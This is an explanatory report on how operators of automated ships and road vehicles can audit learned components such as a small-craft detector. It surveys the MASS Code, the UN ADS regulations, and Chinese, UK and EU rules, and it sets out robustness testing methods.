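# Explaining and auditing machine learning in vehicles and ships: what an operator must be able to test

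## What is a learned component, and who has to check it?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers fitted to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A neural network, the usual kind for camera images, can have many millions of parameters. Road vehicles and ships use learned components to pick out pedestrians or small craft, forecast where other traffic will go and plan manoeuvres. The operator, the company that runs the vehicle or ship, is responsible for its safe use. It often buys the component from another firm, and its engineers can learn little about a neural network from the methods they would use to inspect an engine or ordinary software. Auditing a learned component means checking claims about it against evidence. Explaining it means describing, in terms a person can follow, the factors that produced an output.

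### How a supplier makes a detector

Most detectors of people, vehicles and boats are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input with its correct output, called the label. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how a person labels images for object detection by drawing a box around each object and assigning it a class such as "pedestrian". People make mistakes in this work, and the National Academies warn that a missing box or a wrong class can damage the finished component's performance.

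Training then adjusts the parameters. Write x for an image, y for its label, and f(x; θ) for the component's output when its parameters have the values θ. Training looks for values of θ that make the average error over N examples small:

(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here L, the loss, is a formula that gives a larger number the further the output is from the label. The training software runs a batch of images through the network, computes the loss, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and takes the next batch. Bureau Veritas is a French classification society, a body that surveys ships and certifies them against technical rules. Its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) includes a worked example of a ship detector that trains on 32 images at a time for up to 50 passes through the data, without anyone writing down what a boat looks like.

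A network can reproduce the labels of its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep part of the labelled data out of training and measure performance on it. In the Bureau Veritas example, accuracy is 0.92 on the training data and 0.905 on the held-out test data, against a required minimum of 0.90. The test score is useful only if the two sets are separate. Splitting neighbouring frames of one video between them, for example, would inflate it. A test set from the same harbours, cameras and seasons as the training images also does not show how well the detector will work in other conditions. Engineers call the difference between the data used to develop and test a component and the data it receives in service "distribution shift".

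The developer also decides how to balance missed objects against false alarms. A detector scores each candidate object and reports those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note that the developer of an automated vehicle may accept many false alarms to miss fewer pedestrians. An operator who buys the finished product inherits that choice, often without knowing what the threshold is.

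At deployment the supplier installs the fitted parameters on a processor in the vehicle or ship. Live images arrive without labels, so an error can pass unnoticed unless a person or another sensor catches it. The word "validated" in a supplier's papers can also mislead operators. Bureau Veritas uses "validation" both for comparing versions of a model during development and for the later trial of the whole system on real-world data, so a supplier that reports validation may have done only the comparison.

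### What learned components do on the road and at sea

The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) describes automated driving as a chain of tasks. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the scene, including lanes, objects and the vehicle's own position. Prediction estimates how the people and vehicles in that scene will move. Planning chooses a route and a manoeuvre, and control turns that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. Developers may use a different technique for each task, and if perception misses a pedestrian, the later tasks won't account for that person. Some developers instead train one network to go from sensor data to a planned path, so an outsider may not find an intermediate list of objects to compare with the actual street.

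On ships the learned part is often a smaller piece of a larger system. Bureau Veritas describes a collision-warning function in which a camera records the surroundings, a processor prepares the image and a learned component marks possible targets. Other systems propose a course and speed that avoid a collision. A component trained on engine sensor data can forecast equipment failures. The International Transport Forum considers roads the most complicated environment for automation, but points out that a vessel away from the coast has few visual cues and that waves and wind make it harder to determine its position and control its motion.

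The importance of a component also depends on who acts on its output. Bureau Veritas grades automation from systems that take no action to systems that act alone and inform people only in an emergency. The same boat detector could fall near either end of that scale, since it could assist an officer who keeps a lookout anyway or guide a ship that steers itself.

A supplier designs the system for stated conditions of place, weather, light and traffic, called its operational design domain (ODD). In Bureau Veritas' example of an autonomous navigation system, the conditions include visibility of more than 2 nautical miles, no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles, and at least 90% data coverage from the sensors. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* also includes internal events, such as a component failure,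 in the ODD.

Defining an ODD is easier than keeping a vehicle inside it. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a freeway, but detecting fog requires a camera. If a learned component interprets the camera image, an error about fog can become an error about whether the car should be driving itself at all. New kinds of vehicle and object also appear within the ODD, and a detector that was not trained on examples of them may not register them as new.

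### Why code review and fault analysis fall short

Developers of conventional safety-critical software start from requirements and refine them through design into code, testing as they put the parts together. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that fulfil it. In a neural network, the code mostly multiplies and adds, and much the same code could detect boats or tumours, depending on the parameters. Disclosing the parameters as well does not help much. McDermid and colleagues observe that a model's structure may not match the features people would use to make the same decision, so it remains hard to interpret even when inspected. The International Transport Forum adds that even a designer with a full view of the code may not be able to explain a particular output.

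The National Academies cite a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A reviewer could have read the whole program without suspecting a fault, because no line of it was wrong. Testing the system on a few pictures of bears on grass would have exposed the problem.

Some learned components are easier to understand, such as a small decision tree, which a person can follow branch by branch. Participants at the Forum's roundtable disputed that greater accuracy has to mean less explainability, and they wanted manufacturers to design models from the start so that people can follow them. But the Forum itself says that the techniques that perform best on complex data are the hardest to explain. A camera system offered to an operator today is more likely to use an opaque network.

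More fundamentally, the reviewer has no complete requirement to trace. Nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car. The training data serves as the specification instead, and since no one can collect every possible image with every possible reading from the other sensors, the National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two training examples will produce an output between their labels. Formal proofs cover only restricted kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

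Fault analysis misses hazards that arise when no part has failed. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn, ask how it could fail and work out what would follow. That suits a loose connector or a dead processor, but a detector that fails to detect a grey kayak on grey water has no broken part. The Forum's example is an automated car that turns into a bicycle lane while functioning as designed. A separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers cases where a system works as intended but meets a situation it cannot handle. Operators need to check for such cases as well as for faults, since cameras do fail and the software around a network can feed it an image at the wrong scale.

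### Supplier, operator, supervisor and assessor

The supplier develops the learned component or the automated system that contains it. The operator puts that system into service. Supervisors are the operator's staff who watch over the system and can step in. The assessor, an independent body such as a classification society, a technical service or a public authority, examines the evidence. Other documents use these terms differently. Bureau Veritas calls the supplier a provider and the operating company a deployer, and uses "operator" for the people who use the system, including the crew. The MASS Code's "remote operator" is also a person, who works at a control centre away from the ship.

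| | Shipping company that buys a detector | Robotaxi firm that builds its own system |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A separate technology firm | The firm's own engineers |
| Operator | The shipping company | The same firm |
| Supervisor | The officer on watch, or staff in a control centre ashore | Staff who monitor the fleet |
| Assessor | A classification society or maritime authority | A technical service or vehicle authority |
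| What the operator can inspect | Whatever the contract and the supplier's documents provide | Training data, parameters and test records |

Bureau Veritas divides the work between the supplier and the operator, and the operator's share is demanding. The supplier evaluates the model for properties including robustness and explainability, and provides a report. The operator then has to design and run its own validation on real-world data, including trials in expected and unexpected conditions, and report the results. A shipping company with a handful of vessels is unlikely to employ anyone who has done this before. The guidance also doesn't cover the integration of learned systems into larger ones, such as connecting a detector to a ship's navigation system.

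A robotaxi firm that develops its own driving system has the expertise and access to check it, but lacks independence. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent and that companies rarely share the results. External auditors avoid the objection about independence, but they start with less knowledge and depend on the firm for records. Road transport also has mixed cases. The Forum uses the term Authorised Self-Driving Entity for the organisation that puts an automated vehicle forward for approval, which may be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. A bus company that bought vehicles from such an entity would be in much the same position as the shipping company.

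Neither kind of operator can assume that an assessor has followed the system's development. According to the National Academies, the United States' aviation regulator generally gets involved early in a safety system's development, while its road-vehicle regulator more often gets involved near the end. An assessor who arrives late depends largely on what the supplier chose to record, including the safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

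### What the words mean

Four terms recur in suppliers' documents, and the International Transport Forum has collected standard definitions for three of them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability as a system's ability to express "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people can understand. The German standards body DIN defines interpretability as the property that "elements or features can be assigned meanings". A picture that highlights the pixels behind an alarm would serve explainability, while interpretability would require someone to say what a part of the network represents, perhaps a boat's wake. Usage varies, though. Bureau Veritas defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's internal logic, which is closer to DIN's interpretability. An operator who reads that a product is "explainable" should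 ask the supplier which meaning it intends.

ISO and IEC define robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. Bureau Veritas defines it as stable and reliable performance despite variation or noise in the data or the operating environment. That definition is easier to work with, provided the supplier specifies which variation and how much of it.

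The Forum's glossary has no entry for auditability. Verma and colleagues define it as the capacity of a system and the processes behind it to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards set in advance, whether or not the system is explainable. The Australian government's *Statement 4*, addressed to its own agencies, emphasizes the ability to trace and inspect decisions throughout the system's life. Under either definition, an opaque network can be auditable if its supplier kept good records of the data, tests and changes, and even a readable model is hard to audit without them.

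### An invented example: the small-craft detector

In this invented case, a company operates a cargo ship day and night between small harbours on one coast, in waters it shares with fishing boats, yachts and kayaks. A supplier offers the company a small-craft detector. Cameras on the mast feed a neural network, which draws a box around each craft it detects on a display on the bridge and sounds an alarm for the officer on watch, who still steers the ship. The supplier says the detector finds 98% of craft.

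Suppose the supplier's held-out images contained 5,000 craft, 4,500 by day and 500 by night, and the detector missed 100 of them, all at night. The detector would have found every craft by day but only 80% of those at night, and the claim of 98% would still be true. That claim also leaves out the number of false alarms, the distance at which the detector found the craft, and whether the supplier counted each boat once or once per image.

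Before relying on the figure, the operator has to check the detector's robustness, meaning whether the detection rate holds up in rain, glare, darkness and rough water within the supplier's stated ODD. It also has to identify the modelling assumptions, which are what the supplier took as true when building or testing the detector. The supplier may have assumed a certain camera height, a lens free of salt, or an officer who responds to an alarm within seconds, and these assumptions may not hold on this ship.

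Training-data propriety covers whether the images suit the task and carry correct labels, whether the supplier obtained them lawfully and can trace them to their source, and whether anyone has tampered with them. Bureau Veritas' sample data record lists a set of 50,000 ship and obstacle images as coming mostly from daylight hours. For a ship that also sails at night, that information would be directly relevant to the 98% figure.

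## What do the rules require an operator to be able to check?

The new international rules for automated ships and road vehicles require extensive testing and documentation, but they seldom make the operator responsible for it. At sea, the MASS Code assigns some duties to the operating company and leaves many others unassigned. On the road, two United Nations instruments on automated driving systems (the ADS regulations) place the main duties on the manufacturer. The rules may require someone to check robustness, modelling assumptions or training data without giving the operator a right to see the results.

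### A voluntary code until 2032

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The Code is voluntary, and its requirements use "should" rather than "shall". A flag administration (the government that registers a ship) can still apply them when deciding whether to certify an autonomous ship.

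The IMO (2026) expects a mandatory version of the Code to enter into force on 1 January 2032, so a system installed today could be in service for five years before the Code becomes binding. In December 2026, the IMO's safety committee is due to re-establish a working group to plan a period for governments to gain experience with the Code. Work on the mandatory version is due to follow in 2028, and the IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030.

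The Code covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and have systems for autonomous or remote operation. It applies only where the flag administration considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient. The small-craft detector in the earlier example is a borderline case. The Code defines equipment as autonomous if it determines "control actions" without human intervention. These actions include acquiring and analysing information, which the detector does. But the preamble states that enhanced automation does not in itself make a ship a MASS, and in the example an officer still steers. The company would have to ask its flag administration whether the Code applies. If it does not, the company can still copy the Code's provisions into its contract with the supplier.

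### What people on watch should be able to do

Under paragraph 8.7.1, the operator's supervisors (the crew on board and the remote operators ashore) should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it.

By day, an officer can interpret the detector's box around a yacht and confirm it by looking out of the window. If the detector misses a kayak, it produces neither a box nor an alarm, so the officer has nothing to interpret or verify. An operator that reads 8.7.1 only as a requirement for a clear display would overlook such misses. The operator also has to know how often the detector misses craft, which it can learn only from tests with craft in known positions.

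Supervisors should always be able and prepared to take over from an autonomous function without risk to the outcome of the task (paragraph 8.7.2). They should first have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation (paragraph 8.7.4). Neither paragraph specifies a time in seconds. An operator could measure how long its own officers take to get from the alarm to the first correct action, at night and with other work to do, and compare that with the time the ship needs to turn or stop.

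Paragraph 10.7 applies the same aims to the design of the software, which the supplier mostly controls. The software should deliver accurate and unambiguous information, and people should be able to take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk". It should also let them verify the accuracy of its output at any time during operations, through "timely indicators of task status". This last provision is hard to satisfy for a learned component. A status light can confirm that the detector is running and receiving images, but it can't show how many of the current outputs are right without labels for those images. The officer needs another source to compare the outputs with, such as radar or a second lookout.

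### Data quality and validation before certification

In paragraph 9.9, the IMO wrote only that data management systems should "ensure data accuracy, integrity, and quality". It did not specify whether this covers charts, sensor readings, logs or training images. It also did not set a limit, such as a maximum share of wrong labels, or name who must do the checking. A supplier could claim compliance by showing a well-run database of sensor readings and never mention the images it used for training.

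The provisions on testing are more detailed. Paragraph 9.12.1 calls for simulation followed by tests of the components, their integration and the whole system against design specifications and operational requirements. Testing against a specification works less well for a learned component, because its training data serves as the specification and is incomplete. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should take an active part in validating the system "in real-case scenarios" before it receives its certificates.

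This second paragraph gives the operator's staff their clearest opportunity to see a system at work before approval. However, it covers remote operators and does not mention officers on the bridge. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the system is usable and operationally sound, rather than to measure a detection rate, and it does not specify how many scenarios are needed or how varied they must be. A few successful demonstrations in calm conditions might satisfy it.

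The Code defines validation as testing to prove that a system is effective, dependable and safe in real-world operations, and that it meets requirements representative of normal, abnormal and adverse conditions. Under this definition, a supplier that has only compared versions of its model during development has not validated its product, and the operator can reject a claim that it has.

### Explainable and auditable software

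Chapter 10 contains the principles most relevant to learned components, although it refers to "software" throughout and never mentions machine learning. Under paragraph 10.4, software should be transparent and explainable at every stage of its operational life and for all decision-making processes. The paragraph's second sentence, which describes what this should achieve, repeats, almost word for word, a principle that the US military adopted six years earlier.

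*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Department of Defense in 2020, sets out five principles. Its "Traceable" principle and chapter 10 of the IMO's text both require relevant personnel to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". Both also refer to "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The IMO's text has "autonomous capabilities" where the department's has "AI capabilities". The department's "Reliable" principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing over entire life cycles, and paragraphs 10.1 and 10.2 of the IMO's text apply the same ideas to software on ships. Chapter 10 does not list the department's principles among its references, and the wording may have reached the IMO through another document.

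The Code borrows from the US Department of Defense, which was writing about its own capabilities and personnel. In shipping, the supplier and operator are usually separate companies, and the Code does not define "relevant personnel". If the term means only the supplier's engineers, the operator gains nothing from 10.4. If it includes the operator's technical staff, they should be able to learn where the training images came from and how the supplier tested the result. An operator can settle this by naming its own staff in the purchase contract.

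The two sentences of 10.4 also set different standards. Read literally, the first would rule out many neural networks. A supplier could satisfy the second with good records of its data and methods, without explaining individual decisions. An assessor that certifies an opaque detector will in practice rely on the second.

Paragraph 10.5 applies to operators. "Entities developing, deploying or operating software" should have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and the software should be auditable and traceable to those entities. There should also be arrangements for oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence throughout the software's life. For a shipping company, due diligence would reasonably include examining the supplier's evidence before buying and recording the findings.

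But 10.5 gives the supplier and the operator the same duties without dividing the work between them. Being traceable to an entity means only that someone can identify who is responsible, not that they can trace a figure such as 98% back to the test images. Unlike Verma and colleagues' definition of auditability, 10.5 requires neither independence nor a particular standard. Chapter 10 refers to existing standards on functional safety, software quality and shipboard computer systems, but none of them has machine learning as its main subject. An auditor who followed them closely could therefore examine the code around the network thoroughly and learn little about the network itself.

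### Robustness and bias

Under paragraph 10.6, software should perform in "a stable and resilient manner in a variety of circumstances", and its robustness should be tested and assured over the entire life cycle "within that domain of use". The paragraph does not identify a domain, but the IMO presumably meant the explicit ODD that 10.1 requires. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should also be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD.

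An operator can base a test programme on these paragraphs, since they tie robustness to stated conditions and extend testing beyond delivery. But they set no pass mark, so whether the small-craft detector, which performs worse at night, counts as robust depends on what the parties to the approval accept. The life-cycle requirement does not name the operator but still involves it, because after delivery the operator has the ship, the live images and the record of near misses, and the supplier may have none of them.

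Under paragraph 10.8, software should be designed and developed to "prevent unintended bias". This is stricter than the American principle, which was to take deliberate steps to minimize such bias. The Code does not explain what bias would mean in a ship's system. In a small-craft detector, it could mean reliably finding white fibreglass yachts but missing low wooden fishing boats because the supplier took its pictures in marinas. An operator could check for this by having the supplier report results for each type of craft in the operator's waters.

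### The company's safety management system

Chapter 11 covers the operator's own duties. It calls the operator the "Company", as defined in the International Safety Management Code, the IMO's existing code on how companies run ships safely. Under paragraph 11.2.2, the Company's safety management system should include procedures, plans and instructions for all foreseeable modes of operation. In writing them, the Company should consider risk controls, the interface between people and machines, cyber risks, and the capabilities, limitations and complexity of autonomous functions. The Company should use its internal processes to verify that the procedures are effective.

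That last duty is to verify the Company's procedures, not the software. But a company can't write a sensible instruction for sailing at night with the detector unless it knows how the detector performs at night. If the supplier won't disclose the night-time performance figures, the company has to obtain them through trials or tell its officers to disregard the detector after dark. Paragraph 11.2 is therefore a good basis for demanding test results, although it does not oblige the supplier to provide them.

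The Code's approval process does little to fill that gap. A "submitter", which need not be the operator, applies for approval and should give the flag administration enough information to assess the ship fully, so the administration may know more about the detector than the company that uses it. Under paragraph 15.4, authorized operating and maintenance staff should have access to technical, operating and maintenance manuals, but a manual can be complete without describing the training data.

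Of the paragraphs on oversight, design, software and management discussed here, only 10.5 and 11.2 place duties on the operating company itself. Paragraphs 8.7.1, 9.12.2 and 10.7 concern its staff. The others describe properties that data or software should have, without specifying who must demonstrate them. None sets a measurable threshold for accuracy, robustness, explainability or bias. The only fixed minimum in Chapters 8 to 11 is the 30 days for which logged data must be kept, which is unrelated to how well a component performs.

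The general benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". For each case, the submitter and the flag administration should agree on evaluation criteria, which can include numbers. The criteria are flexible because the IMO wanted a goal-based code that would not block new technology, and because a detection rate suitable for the open ocean could be far too low for a harbour full of kayaks. As a result, two administrations may accept different evidence for the same product, so an operator should obtain the agreed criteria along with the certificate.

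### On the road, the duties fall on the manufacturer

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals.

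Regulation 185 and GTR 26 did not take effect everywhere with the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will enter into force around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of GTR 26 into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. The United States is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027.

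The instruments apply to automation at Level 3, where the system drives and the person may stop watching the road but must take over when called on, and above. They do not cover ordinary driver assistance, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. They would therefore not help a bus company whose vehicles have a driver at the wheel and a pedestrian warning system based on machine learning.

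For vehicles within their scope, the regulations have four main elements, all of which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes as duties of the manufacturer:

- a safety management system, which is the organization's set of processes for finding and controlling risks
- validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely
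- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service

UN News (2026) reports that the management system must cover the full life cycle and be audited, and that test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria. Under the draft GTR, authorities would assess whether the evidence is suitable and could require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The safety case must show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

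The working group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on conventional vehicle tests with a fixed procedure and a pass mark, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The safety benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance would clarify that this is a general, technology-neutral concept, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Like the MASS Code's benchmark of a conventional ship, it has to be argued over in a safety case before anyone can measure it.

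This arrangement works reasonably well for a robotaxi firm that builds its own system, because the firm has to produce the safety case itself and its fleet staff can read it. A bus company that buys finished vehicles takes no part in the exchange between manufacturer and authority. It can see that the vehicle has approval, but it needs the safety case, or a detailed summary, to know which streets and weather the manufacturer assumed.

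Approval may also leave gaps. A September 2026 paper from the United Kingdom, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. These mismatches may be drafting errors, but until WP.29 resolves them, an operator should not assume that an approval authority has separately tested every property the Regulation requires.

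Another British paper considers approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do for tyres and lamps. An independent audit of the system could then serve several vehicle types. The paper also warns that legal responsibility could become unclear and that suppliers might withhold information from vehicle manufacturers. A bus company, one step further down the supply chain, would probably find it even harder to get that information.

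### Rules on AI itself are still under discussion

The official guidance on the ADS regulations, which went to WP.29's November 2026 session, covers how to prove compliance, structure a safety case and monitor vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs does not list learned components as a separate topic. The May draft was meant to explain the rules without creating new obligations, so even a detailed passage on training data would not by itself give an operator anything to enforce.

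Several governments think the general rules need additions. In October 2026 Japan raised the case of systems in which one network performs the whole driving task. It pointed out that it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

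The Netherlands has suggested adding an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover the data life cycle, model development, verification, changes and monitoring in operation. Of the proposals before the UN groups, this one comes closest to a check of training data, but it would regulate the organization's processes and include no AI tests for individual products. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company has a procedure for checking labels without learning how many labels are wrong.

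Earlier UN work on AI was also general. A 2023 draft resolution, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that developers validate and assess AI systems before deployment and respect data protection rules. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the ADS regulations. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the latest date for final ones.

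### China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. A Level 4 system does not depend on a person to take over. China published the standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and on 1 July 2028 for all types, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) and adds more detailed provisions.

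Some of those provisions describe behaviour that an operator can observe. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle does not take over when required, the system must be capable of changing lanes and should aim to stop safely at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop within its lane. The system must switch on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate it until the vehicle has been restarted. A fleet company could test this on a closed track without access to the network's parameters. The test would verify the response to a failed takeover, but not whether the system detects every pedestrian on the way to the kerb.

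The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to regulating the operator as a separate party. Under the Act, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. On journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving, a licensed operator detects and deals with problems, such as a vehicle stopping in a live lane. One company may fill both roles. The Act allows ministers to create the licensing scheme through regulations, with conditions on matters such as the operator's repute, finances and competence.

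Those duties would give an operator a strong reason to understand the system's limits. The Act itself does not require the operator to test robustness or examine training data, but the licensing regulations could. In 2025 the government announced that it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so a company that prepares for a licence in late 2026 is relying partly on what it expects the rules to be.

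The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements on training data, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it does not apply them directly to much of transport. Annex I, section B lists EU laws on motor vehicles, marine equipment, railways and aviation. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by those laws is exempt from most of the Act. The provisions that still apply mainly require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the transport laws.

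The requirements that the Commission must take into account concern the system, including its data, documentation and robustness. The Act separately sets out the duties of "deployers", its term for organizations that use AI systems. If the Commission carries the listed requirements into vehicle law, they may well apply to the manufacturer and change nothing for the operator. The EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already follow this pattern by requiring the manufacturer to set up the safety management system and report data from vehicles in use to the authorities.

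At sea, whether the exclusion applies depends on the equipment. EU marine equipment law covers items that international conventions require a ship to carry and a flag state to approve, such as radar. An optional small-craft detector may not be one of them. It would then fall outside the exclusion, but probably also outside the Act's high-risk category, so the detailed requirements would probably still not apply.

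### Who has to make each check

The table shows who is responsible for each check as of December 2026. An operator that builds its own system is also responsible for the checks assigned to the manufacturer.

| Rule | Robustness | Modelling assumptions | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code (voluntary) | Nobody by name. The operator's remote staff should take part in validation. | The submitter documents them for approval. The operator should account for the system's limitations in its procedures. | Nobody by name. Data sources should be auditable, and developers and operators share a general duty of due diligence. |
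| ADS regulations (Regulation 185 not yet in force; GTR 26 depends on national adoption) | The manufacturer tests, and an authority reviews the evidence. | The manufacturer defends them in its safety case. | The manufacturer, through its general safety management. A separate AI management system is only a proposal. |
| GB 44721:2026 (from July 2027 for new types) | The manufacturer, including set behaviour when a person fails to take over. | The manufacturer, to the extent that China follows the draft GTR. | The manufacturer, on the same basis. |
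| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (licensing not yet in operation) | The authorised entity answers for the driving. The operator would handle problems during journeys. | The authorised entity. Any duty on the operator depends on the licensing regulations. | No express duty on the operator in the Act. |
| EU AI Act, for the vehicles and marine equipment it largely excludes | No direct duty on the operator. | No direct duty on the operator. | No direct duty on the operator. |

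## How can an operator test robustness, and what can be proved?

Neither the MASS Code nor the ADS regulations sets a pass mark for robustness, so an operator that wants one has to design its own test and decide how much evidence is enough. Most of that evidence will be statistical, gathered by trying the component in many conditions and counting the failures. Mathematical proofs are also possible for some neural networks, but they establish only narrow statements, which seldom concern the conditions that would worry a ship's officer.

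It makes sense to start with the cheap tests. An operator can first split the supplier's existing results by condition, then add rain, glare and sensor faults to the test images, search a simulator for failures and try patterns designed to cause errors in the network. Trials with the real ship or vehicle cost the most, and the earlier results help the operator decide what to focus on in them.

### What counts as a failure

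A requirement such as "detects kayaks" is too vague to test. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on the University of York's website, start by turning requirements into explicit tests, which requires knowledge of both the application and the network. They also want each test to relate to the system's actual use. For an autonomous car, they consider robustness to changes in weather more meaningful than robustness to image contrast.

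The distance at which the small-craft detector first detects a craft matters because a ship making 10 knots covers 300 metres in about 58 seconds. A kayak first detected at 300 metres may therefore leave the officer too little time to act. The operator could define one trial as one craft approaching the ship, and count it as a failure unless the alarm sounds before the craft is within a stated distance. Three hundred video frames of the same approach would then count as one trial. The operator should also record false alarms per hour, since a detector that raised an alarm at every wave would miss no kayaks but be useless.

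### Splitting the results by condition

An average can hide a weakness, as the small-craft detector's 98% did. A detector that scored 99% on 900 daylight images and 89% on 100 dusk images would also average 98%, since 891 + 89 = 980. Its miss rate at dusk would be eleven times its daytime rate, and on a ship that met half its small craft at dusk and half in daylight, its expected detection rate would be 94%.

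The dusk figure is uncertain. With 11 misses in 100 independent images, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 81% to 94%, and a few wrong labels could change the result by several percentage points. An operator should therefore ask for the number of examples used to calculate each percentage.

The ODD lists the conditions, but their combinations multiply quickly. Four kinds of light, four of weather, three sea states and four types of craft make 192 combinations, and testing 300 encounters in each would require 57,600 encounters. The operator therefore has to pick the combinations that are common or dangerous on its own routes, such as low wooden boats against a setting sun at a harbour entrance. It should name them before it sees the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that makes the system look good.

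Location can affect accuracy as much as lighting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a network trained on German traffic signs. Its accuracy was 96.5% on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese signs, so its error rate on Chinese signs was about five times the German one. Unfamiliar categories do not explain the fall, because the developers had removed the classes of sign with no German counterpart. A bus company that moves vehicles between countries would have good reason to repeat the test, even if the supplier's ODD just lists "urban roads".

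### Adding rain, glare and sensor faults

If the supplier has few pictures of bad weather, testers can simulate it in existing pictures. They take held-out images, add an effect such as rain at several strengths, keep the labels and compare the results before and after. Both versions show the same boats, so any drop in performance comes from the added effect.

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues tested standard detectors on street scenes and everyday photographs altered with 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog, blur and camera noise, at five strengths. Performance fell to as little as 30–60% of its level on clean images, and training on artificially restyled images recovered a good part of the loss. Those detectors are now old and current ones may do better, but the method works with any detector that the operator or supplier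 can run on stored images.

Tests for a ship need to include some effects that tests for a car do not, such as dried salt on the lens, glitter on the water and a horizon that tilts as the hull rolls. Software can simulate these, and an operator can check the simulation cheaply by spraying salt water on the camera housing in harbour and filming a moored dinghy before and after. If simulated spray lowers the detector's score by 3 percentage points and real spray lowers it by 20, the simulated results are of little use.

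To simulate sensor faults, testers can freeze the picture, drop frames, knock the camera slightly out of line or send the network an image at the wrong scale. The tests should check whether the system reports the fault as well as whether it still finds boats, because a frozen picture of empty sea produces no alarms and looks to the officer like a night with no traffic.

A person should look at the most heavily corrupted images too. If nobody can make out the kayak, the supplier has found a limit of the camera and should record it in the ODD.

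### Searching a simulator for failures

In a simulator, testers can run encounters that would be too dangerous or too rare to stage. They can work through a fixed list or use search software that varies the speeds, angles and timing, keeps the cases that came closest to a collision, and varies those again. The International Transport Forum warns that manufacturers may overfit their systems to known scenarios, and recommends continual updates and randomized scenarios. An operator can also withhold some scenarios from the supplier.

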